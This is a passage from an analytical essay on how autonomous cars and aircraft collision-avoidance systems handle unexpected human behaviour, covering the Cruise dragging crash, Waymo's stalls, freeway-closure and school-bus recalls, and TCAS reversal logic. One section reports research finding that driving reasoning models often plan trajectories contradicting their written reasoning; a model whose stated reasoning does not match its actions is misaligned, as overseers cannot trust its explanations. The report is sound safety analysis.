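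A planner's safety guarantee covers only the human actions it considers. If it allows for a pedestrian walking on or stopping, but not turning back, it will classify passing behind her at full speed as safe. Covering more cases soon requires much more computation. Five pedestrians with three possible actions each produce 243 combinations, before allowing for anyone to change their mind twice. According to Zheng and colleagues, methods for physical hazards typically come with formal guarantees, while those for unfamiliar situations rely heavily on testing.

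Each path must also end somewhere the vehicle can stay safe after the plan runs out. A car can do this by stopping. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so each of its paths must end on a course that keeps it clear of the other aircraft.

### Can a model that reasons in words think of the missing case?

A person watching the street might notice the speeding van and expect the woman to step back. Developers hope that driving models trained on language as well as images will make similar inferences about rare events. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a model that writes out a chain of causes and decisions and then generates a trajectory. Its developers first trained it on examples of such reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs, to improve the reasoning and make the trajectory match it. Another AI model's scores for reasoning quality rose by 45%, and scores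 for consistency between reasoning and action rose by 37%.

Writing out its reasoning takes a driving model time, which matters when a pedestrian can reverse direction in under a second. In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labelled 416,119 frames of rare driving situations with the objects that should affect the decision and the reasons they should. Training on these labels improved predicted trajectories and shortened the reasoning, saving an average of 0.32 seconds per frame. A car at 30 km/h travels 2.7 metres in that time.

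However, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, found that these models often plan actions that don't match their written reasoning. They collected 1,000 unusual scenes and compared the actions in each model's reasoning with those in its planned trajectory. Depending on the model, at least one action differed in 50% to 97% of scenes. For example, a model might write that it should slow down for a closed lane, then plan to continue at the same speed.

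For eight of the ten models, carrying out the written actions with a simple motion model gave better plans than the models' own trajectories. For the two best planners, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the models' own trajectories were better. Alpamayo 2 had the highest planning score, but its trajectories carried out all of its written actions in only 14% of scenes.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models handle rare events better than other driving models. Their scores mostly support this. On a scale where 10 is driving like an expert and 0 is a crash, Alpamayo 2 averaged 5.06, compared with 3.52 for the best model without reasoning, but one of the four reasoning models scored only 3.13. The written reasoning may not be why the others did better. When the researchers blocked the part of Alpamayo 2 that generates trajectories from accessing the reasoning, the model scored 5.10,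 about the same as before. Differences in training data or model design could explain the better driving.

This makes it risky to let such a model drive just because its explanation is sensible. It would be safer to have the model suggest cases to a contingency planner, such as "she may step back because of the van". The planner could then check that the car's first move leaves room for that case, and a bad suggestion would usually waste only a little time. Wagner and colleagues' scenes mostly involve roadworks, accidents, bad weather and fast overtaking, and the other road users do not react to the car, so we can infer little from the scores about how often a model would suggest that the woman might turn back.

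## Is stopping or giving way always safe?

A stationary car usually does no harm, but it can block an ambulance or leave a passenger stuck beside an attacker. A car that moves off again to find a better place to stop can also injure someone, as a robotaxi did in San Francisco in October 2023. Most of the planners described so far keep stopping as a fallback, on the assumption that a stationary car is harmless.

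### The Cruise collision

The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) published a reconstruction of the collision by the engineering firm Exponent, based on the car's data. At 9:29 pm on 2 October, the empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman then started across the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

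| Seconds from robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | Robotaxi hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Robotaxi stops |
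| 1.83 | 0 | Robotaxi moves off again |
| 8.8 | 0 | Robotaxi stops for good |

The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that pointed to a collision between them. But it checked only whether either path conflicted with the robotaxi's own, and neither did. It did not account for one road user knocking another into the robotaxi's lane.

Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, by Exponent's own calculation, a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the pedestrian landed, would have stopped the robotaxi in time. This casts doubt on Exponent's conclusion that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from where it later struck her, and with a half-second response and firm braking it needed about 10 metres to stop. Exponent's claim that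 a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, since drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

The second movement came from a rule about what to do after a crash. The software chose how to stop based on what the car had hit and where the impact was on the car. The right response to this collision was an emergency stop. For a side impact, which the software ranked as less severe, it chose an "outermost lane stop", pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic.

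The software located the impact using tracking data from just before contact. At that moment, the relevant lidar sensors were picking up only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, so the rule might still have done no harm, but the car's map had the edge of that lane wrong, and the software rejected the spot as a place to stop.

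The car therefore set off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because the software treated one wheel turning out of step with the others as a fault. Koopman says it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. The woman survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

Fixing the sensor and map errors would not have made the rule safe, because someone hit by the side of a car can also end up under a wheel. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone is, including anyone underneath. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the company said the defect caused a car to try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

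Koopman speculates that Cruise's designers may have wanted to get cars out of the way quickly because critics had attacked the company for blocking traffic. Blocked traffic can also be dangerous.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for replies.

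Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Some reports incorrectly gave this as 1,500 stalled cars. In 96% of cases the car drove on by itself, but about 60 had to wait for someone to come and move them.

One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third car. A city bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

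The city received 42 reports of problems with autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA warns that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

Each stop was a reasonable precaution for a single car, but the harm came from hundreds of cars stopping at the same time. Human drivers are less likely to do this because they don't share software or a helpline. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them may have meant moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

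Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small. It has since arranged to tell its cars about regional power cuts. During these outages, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, a Waymo director said in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

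That should help with dark signals, but cars can get stuck for other reasons. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were caught in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, and that the mayor then asked for statewide standards. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November after cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams. Philip Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

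### What remote staff can settle

Remote staff are too slow to prevent most collisions. When the woman turns back, the car has three seconds to respond, and a remote operator would need most of that time to understand the scene. In the Cruise crash, staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

Remote staff can help once a car has stopped somewhere safe and needs guidance that can wait, such as how to get round a parked lorry. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes Waymo's remote staff as giving the cars guidance. However, a San Francisco fire chief said that these staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so firefighters have to.

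Staff can also misjudge what they see. One of Cruise's remote staff saw the woman on the car's bonnet and heard the bumps, yet the team reported it as a "minor collision". A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise did.

The number of staff also matters, because a team that copes easily on an ordinary day can fall far behind when demand rises by a third. KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. Suppose each request takes a minute, so the team can answer 70 a minute. At 60 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 80, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a new request has 300 others ahead of it and waits more than four minutes.

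Since July 2026, California has required companies to let emergency crews reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. The rule addresses delays like the 53-minute call, but a quick answer doesn't guarantee that the car will move quickly.

Koopman wants cars to wait for remote staff after a collision, and the power cut does not undermine his case. The penalties used earlier were one unit per second of delay for each car and a million for hitting someone. A one-minute wait that holds up the robotaxi and 20 cars behind it therefore has a penalty of 1,260 units, so waiting is better whenever the chance of injuring someone by moving is above about 0.13%. The chance is surely higher than that after the car has hit an unidentified object that might be a person. A dark signal is different because the car already has a safe procedure to follow, and waiting may hold up an ambulance.

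### If pedestrians know the car will yield

Giving way can also change how people behave the next time. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. The table illustrates this with invented payoffs, listing the pedestrian's first and the car's second.

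| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 0, −1 | −1,000, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

For the pedestrian, stepping out has an expected payoff of −1,000 × p, where p is the chance that the car will drive on, and waiting has a payoff of −1. Stepping out is therefore better only if p is below one in a thousand. Human drivers may be drunk, distracted or impatient, so waiting is often wise. If the car always yields, p is zero, and stepping out has a payoff of 0, which is better than waiting.

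Millard-Ball's model suggests that pedestrians will be able to "act with impunity" around autonomous vehicles, according to his university, UC Santa Cruz. The cars would lose time on busy streets, which could discourage people from using them. Soni and Fox similarly argue that pedestrians learn to assert priority every time.

The argument assumes that people can tell which cars are driverless. The Drive notes that as long as human drivers share the road, pedestrians may be unsure which kind of car is coming and wait. This objection is weaker where people have learned to recognise Waymo's white Jaguars. A stronger objection is that no car can always yield. Someone who steps out 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, trusting that "they always stop", will be hit.

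Most evidence from the street comes from individual incidents. The man in Denver who traps Waymos with traffic cones is relying on their caution. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports vandalism in San Francisco that left a Waymo passenger "helpless and in grave danger". A human driver might have driven away. These cases show that a few people will exploit or attack a stationary robotaxi, but not that ordinary pedestrians are stepping out more often. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same crossings.

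Many people would welcome the change Millard-Ball predicts. CityLab's *How Driverless Cars Could Empower Pedestrians* (2016) points out that most American roads suit drivers and are inconvenient or dangerous for pedestrians. Millard-Ball thinks autonomous vehicles may encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking. A car that always gives way at crossings suits a city that cares more about a pedestrian's wait than a passenger's.

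This is a good reply to complaints about slow taxis. It is a weaker reply when buses and ambulances are stuck behind them, and it doesn't justify letting someone trap a passenger. People who get used to stepping out in front of robotaxis may also do the same in front of a human driver who isn't looking.

### The driver behind

Stopping for a pedestrian can endanger whoever is following. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h with a human driver one second, or 14 metres, behind. The robotaxi brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, then brakes at the same rate, and hits the robotaxi at about 38 km/h. If the robotaxi brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead and the driver responds as before, still braking at 8, the driver stops with about 5 metres to spare.

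The gentler stop takes 24 metres instead of 12, so it works only if the car starts braking early. This is another reason to slow down even when the evidence of danger is weak. If someone is already in the road and gentle braking would not stop the car in time, hard braking is still usually right, because the people in the car have protection that the pedestrian lacks.

False alarms are the difficult case because braking for one puts the driver behind at risk and benefits nobody. The US crash reports do not show how often this happens, because they do not reliably distinguish needless braking from inattention by the driver behind.

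### Making the cars more assertive

Waymo has responded to some of these problems by making its cars less deferential. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the cars used to let others go first at stop signs and could sit for minutes behind a double-parked car. Now they set off more promptly and will cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic. He said Waymo could not have expanded in San Francisco without this change. *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* (WDEF) reports that Waymo also says assertive driving makes its cars more predictable.

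Predictability is a sensible aim. In the cases of hesitation described earlier, people seemed unsure what a turning car would do. A car that goes when it has priority is easier to predict than one that hesitates.

But some of the new behaviour is hard to defend on those grounds. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it. Wilkins argues in Futurism that Waymo is undermining its main selling point, safety. In *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, Maxwell (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

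Waymo's crash figures do not support the claim that its cars have become more dangerous overall. In late 2025, the company reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers have, and the figure has since risen to 95%. But both figures are based on very few crashes and exclude near misses, which would increase first if the cars drove slightly more assertively.

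The Cruise collision shows why autonomous cars should be especially cautious about accelerating near pedestrians. While the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the higher speed raised the car's stopping distance from about 2 metres to nearly 7. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk, and that if the woman had seen the Nissan coming, she might have run back across the robotaxi's path.

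A car can be assertive without taking that risk. It can save time by going round a parked truck when the other lane is clear, or by taking its turn at a stop sign, and still have room to brake if someone does something unexpected. Speeding up towards a person who is still crossing saves perhaps a second and uses up the room the car would need to brake if that person turned back.

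## When is the unexpected human giving an order?

Waymo's more assertive cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Passing a school bus that way while its red lights are flashing is illegal, because the bus driver is ordering traffic to stop. An officer who waves cars through a red light is also giving an order, as are a patrol officer who weaves across a freeway to slow traffic and a road crew that closes a lane with cones. The most important fact about these people is what they want the car to do, and a forecast of their movements leaves that out.

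### Why passing a patrol car can be the wrong answer

Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes how the California Highway Patrol runs a traffic break. One or more patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in front of them, which crews use to remove debris or deal with an accident.

Suppose a ladder is lying in the road four miles ahead. A patrol car starts holding traffic to 30 mph just after the last free driver goes by at 65 mph. That driver reaches the ladder in 3.7 minutes and the held traffic reaches it in 8, so a worker has about four minutes to run out and fetch it. If a robotaxi passes the patrol car three minutes after the hold starts and speeds up to 65 mph, it reaches the ladder at 5.3 minutes, when the worker may still be in the road.

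Better prediction of the patrol car would not help, since the planner could use a perfect forecast of the zigzags to time its overtaking. Staying behind delays the robotaxi by about 160 seconds, which is a penalty of 160 on the scale used earlier (one per second of delay and a million for hitting someone). If passing has a one in ten thousand chance of a serious collision with the patrol car, its expected penalty is 100, so the planner passes.

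That sum leaves out the worker, whom the car can't detect yet. A 50% chance that someone is in the road ahead, with a one in a thousand chance of hitting them, adds another 500 units to the total for passing, which makes staying behind clearly better. But the planner would have to guess these numbers, whereas the officer knows why the road ahead has to be empty. The worker is also relying on the officer, and steps out only because the traffic is supposed to stay back. The software is therefore safer if it treats the order as a limit on what the car may do and optimises only within that limit.

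### What a car has to recognise

To obey an order, the software must detect it, work out whether it applies to this car, and know when it ends.

| Order | Signs of it | What it overrides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer directing a junction | Uniform, position in the road, arm signals | Traffic lights and signs | The officer gives a new signal or stops directing traffic |
| Traffic break | Patrol car with flashing lights, weaving slowly | Freedom to overtake | The patrol car stops holding traffic back |
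| Lane closure | Signs, cones, barriers | Lane markings and the car's map | After the last cone |
| School bus stop | Flashing red lights, extended stop arm | Freedom to pass a stopped vehicle | The lights go off and the arm folds in |

A car can easily misjudge when an order has ended. If a lorry passes between the car and an officer who has told it to wait, the order still applies while the officer is hidden. Software that responds only to what the cameras detect at that moment will treat the junction as normal again. It needs to store the order, much as Uber's software needed to store the path of the woman in Tempe.

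A driver can easily follow some orders without understanding them. Hogan was confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the swerving police car. A robotaxi would do the same if it had a rule against overtaking a patrol car that is weaving with its lights on. Caution doesn't work as well at a junction. A car that stays put because it can't interpret an officer's wave is disobeying the officer and holding up everyone behind it.

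### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

On 11 April, a Waymo drove past a ramp closure sign into planned roadworks on a Phoenix freeway, according to the company's recall report to NHTSA. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones into lanes where people were working. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said the car "started freaking out" as it approached the merge.

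Waymo restricted freeway driving again, saying its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second fault is more troubling, because a car could detect the cones and still drive between them if the planner treated the closure as one factor among several.

Waymo's remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo made it easier for remote staff to help, too. The company began resuming freeway service on 25 June and finished updating all 3,871 vehicles four days later.

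The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, another tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Rivers (2026) writes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. A video shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

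The exact dates are uncertain. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, published on 17 November, places both incidents in the previous week. According to Rivers's summary, the recall documents list three closed-lane incidents on 9 November, which may be the ones involving the three cars near Burlingame.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's from the state's freeways on 11 November. The restriction covers both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment, even after the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents.

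The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo then paused freeway trips nationwide. It had been offering them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Trips on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with a trained person behind the wheel.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo had not found a permanent remedy, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. Before the cars can return to California freeways, the DMV wants proof that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not said when it will decide.

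The second recall covers junctions where a person is directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the car probably moved off once it could no longer detect the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

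Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", but its new recall documents list 11 closed-lane entries in 40 days, which are hard to describe as isolated so soon after a fix. Eight happened between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, and none caused a collision or injury. The earlier recall report described 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The risk per mile may have fallen since then, because the fleet had grown by about a sixth in between and neither count allows for how far the cars drove on freeways.

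The company also points to its 95% reduction in serious crashes, but that figure does not cover freeways.

### School buses

Waymo's cars had already disobeyed a different kind of order in 2025, a school bus's signal to stop. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software included a feature to keep cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Because of this feature, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The problem began after Waymo released new software on 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do.

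The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, and police issued no citation. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and thought earlier incidents were likely, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated every affected car so that it would no longer prioritize moving out of the way over staying stopped. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles and reported 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

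The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Austin asked Waymo to stop running its cars when children were travelling to and from school. Before the recall, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to.

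By January 2026, Austin's count had reached 23, and a district spokesman told Education Week (2026) that the violations had continued after the recall and update.

One of the January cases had a different cause: a remote agent's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that stopped correctly for a school bus at about 7:55 am on 12 January. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

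Five human drivers also passed the same bus. This may have made the scene look normal to the agent, although the NTSB has not yet explained the mistake. Their behaviour also shows why a planner shouldn't copy the traffic around it when deciding whether an order applies. Under Texas law, a driver must wait until the bus moves off, its signals turn off or the bus driver waves them on, whatever other drivers do.

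On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. This does not establish that the original fault persisted, because cars can pass a bus for other reasons, as the January case shows.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is useful evidence that its fix worked. Before the fix, the company received 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. If the rate had fallen by much less than 90%, zero citations would be unlikely. This assumes that police are as likely to issue citations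 as before and that Waymo's cars still meet buses as often. The count also doesn't include violations that nobody reported.

### Can an update fix a rare mistake?

Updating software has an advantage over retraining human drivers. Waymo changed more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, and those cars will not slip back into old habits as tired drivers can. But an update also caused the school bus fault, when an improvement to prediction activated a problem in a feature that had been harmless until then. Engineers therefore have to test each update in situations it was not meant to affect, including ones a car encounters only occasionally.

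A fix also usually addresses only one cause, but several causes can produce what the public sees as the same behaviour. Stopping the cars from prioritising the bus's progress could not protect against a remote worker's wrong answer. A better detector of construction zones may not help a car behind a weaving patrol car, where there may be no cones to detect. Even when the company truthfully reports that it has removed the fault it found, the cars can still disobey the same order for another reason.

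Confirming a fix takes much longer than installing one. Waymo filed its school bus recall 23 days after finishing the update, whereas the clean record since March took months to build. Replaying old incidents in simulation is quicker, but it mostly tests causes engineers already know about.

Waymo's repeated failures suggest that a company should keep its cars away from a dangerous situation until it has evidence that an update works there, though they don't show that updates can't work. Waymo is now doing this by staying off freeways. Austin's request to keep the cars off the road at school times would have had a similar effect, but would have required Waymo to suspend service twice a day. It is harder to keep cars away from police officers, who can start directing traffic anywhere.

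A shared fault can also put several cars into the same danger at once, as it did with the seven cars on 18 May. When one robotaxi enters a closure, the company could immediately route the others away from it, before finding the cause. This is quicker than a software update and would prevent at least some of the later entries.

### What operators owe emergency crews

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which underlies the traffic codes of most European countries, requires road users to promptly obey officials directing traffic, even when their instructions contradict lights or signs. It also requires those officials to be easy to identify from a distance, by day and night. California makes it an offence to wilfully disobey a uniformed officer's lawful traffic directions.

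These rules assume that a driver can hear an officer shouting and worries about getting a ticket. Lawmakers have had to find replacements for both. Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose main duties took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when its car breaks a traffic law. Each driverless car must have a device that lets emergency crews talk to remote staff, and the company must run a dedicated phone line for those crews, which it must now answer within 30 seconds.

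The same law lets emergency officials send a company an electronic message marking out an area. Within two minutes, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. This suits a fire or a flooded street, but it is too slow for a traffic break, because a car at 65 mph covers more than two miles in that time. Officers weaving across a freeway also have little opportunity to send a message.

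California, Arizona and Texas also require companies to give responders a plan for dealing with their cars. A typical plan explains how to reach remote staff, how to tell whether the car is driving itself and how to move it safely. These plans help after a car has stopped in the wrong place, as many did in San Francisco's power cut. They are less useful to an officer standing in a junction who needs the car to respond to a raised hand immediately.

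### People who only look official

A car that obeys gestures can obey the wrong person. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. The person may be a prankster or a passer-by helping to direct traffic after an accident.

The risk depends heavily on whether the person is telling the car to stop or to go. Suppose each second of delay counts as one unit of harm and a collision counts as a million. If obeying a signal to stop delays the car by two minutes (120 units), and ignoring a genuine one carries a one in a thousand chance of hitting someone (1,000 units), the car should stop when there is more than a 12% chance that the signal is genuine. Now suppose someone waves the car through a red light. If waiting means a needless one-minute delay when the wave is genuine (60 units), and going carries a one in a thousand chance of a collision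 when it isn't (1,000 units), the car should go only if it is at least 94% sure that the wave is genuine.

These numbers are invented, but the difference is so large that one certainty threshold can't suit both signals. The car can also reduce the danger by checking the road. If its sensors confirm that the crossing traffic has stopped, and this cuts the chance of a collision to one in 100,000, the second threshold falls from 94% to about 14%. Checking the road may therefore matter more for safety than checking the uniform, although a stranger's wave still gives the car no legal right to pass a red light.

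The same check protects against a bad instruction from a real officer. An officer may wave a car forward without noticing a child who has just stepped off the kerb. The wave overrides the red light, but the car should still wait until the way is clear. An order is harder to handle when it would take the car outside its permitted area. Hogan gives the example of police diverting a robotaxi onto a highway that it isn't allowed to use. The car could reasonably stop and ask remote staff for another route, provided that doing so doesn't block the diversion.

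Remote staff also have authority over the car, and the agent in Michigan gave it a wrong answer. Companies could let one person make a car more cautious at any time but require stronger evidence before anyone makes it less cautious. A car that had detected a possible stop arm would stay put until a second person checked the video or the bus moved off. This would sometimes hold up traffic behind a bus that had only broken down, but without the rule, one mistaken click could send a car past children.

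If a car obeys every signal to stop, people can also hold it in place on purpose, as the man in Denver did with traffic cones, because a cone looks the same whoever put it there. The company could check whether a road authority has announced a closure, but crews also put out cones in emergencies before anyone has time to announce one, so a missing announcement doesn't prove that the cones are fake. The car should stop first and alert a person, who can look at the scene, talk to the passenger and call the police if someone is holding the car there on purpose.

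## What does a collision avoidance system do when a pilot does not respond as assumed?

An airliner's collision avoidance system issues instructions that the pilots have to carry out. The usual system is TCAS II (Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System). At least 25,000 aircraft carry it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from EUROCONTROL, the body that coordinates European air traffic. TCAS II is a last resort for when controllers and the pilots' own lookout have failed to keep two aircraft apart.

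### Opposite instructions

TCAS II sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance and altitude. It estimates the time until two aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. If a collision looks possible, the crew first hears "traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, the system issues a resolution advisory to climb, descend or level off. It never issues an advisory to turn, because it cannot track sideways movement accurately enough. When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units exchange data so that their advisories are in opposite vertical directions.

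The calculation assumes a standard pilot who responds within five seconds and changes the aircraft's vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose two airliners are flying level at the same altitude and receive advisories 20 seconds before they would meet. Both crews respond after five seconds, and 3.1 seconds later one aircraft is climbing and the other descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They pass about 670 feet apart. If one crew does nothing, they still pass about 340 feet apart, well outside the 100 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Going the wrong way is much more dangerous than not responding, because if one crew does so at the same rate, the vertical gap is zero.

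### Überlingen and the reversal logic

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS issued an advisory to climb to the Tupolev's crew and an advisory to descend to the Boeing's crew. A controller who did not know about these advisories told the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

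Both aircraft had version 7.0 of the TCAS software, which could reverse an advisory that was not working, for example from descend to climb. But EUROCONTROL explains that it failed to reverse advisories when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. This can easily happen when one crew manoeuvres opposite to its advisory, because both aircraft then climb or descend together.

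The danger was already apparent seventeen months earlier, when a Boeing 747's crew near Yaizu, Japan, followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS advisory to climb, while a DC-10's crew followed an advisory to descend. Both crews swerved at the last moment and the aircraft missed each other, but the manoeuvres injured 100 people. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) includes a mid-2002 estimate that an aircraft in European airspace would receive a late reversal about once in 213,000 flight hours because the other aircraft was moving against its advisory.

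According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which helped test the software, engineers proposed a major change to the reversal logic in 2004, and the improved logic became part of version 7.1. If two aircraft keep converging because one crew is not following its advisory, the software reverses the complying crew's advisory and changes the other crew's advisory to match what they are already doing. If only one aircraft has TCAS, the software can still reverse that crew's advisory when both aircraft are moving in the same direction.

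The software issues this reversal only after giving the crew at least ten seconds to comply with the first advisory, and never in the last four seconds before closest approach. In the 20-second example, that leaves a six-second window. If the complying crew takes three seconds to respond to the reversal and then accelerates upwards at a third of *g*, a reversal with ten seconds left produces a gap of about 230 feet. With seven seconds left, the gap is only about 86 feet, which is too small to prevent an NMAC if the aircraft are also close horizontally. The new logic can protect a crew from someone else's mistake only if that crew quickly follows two contradictory instructions in a row.

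International rules now also require the software to monitor whether its own aircraft is following its instructions. If the crew is not complying, the software must stop assuming that they will and choose the best instruction using a prediction based on the aircraft's actual vertical speed.

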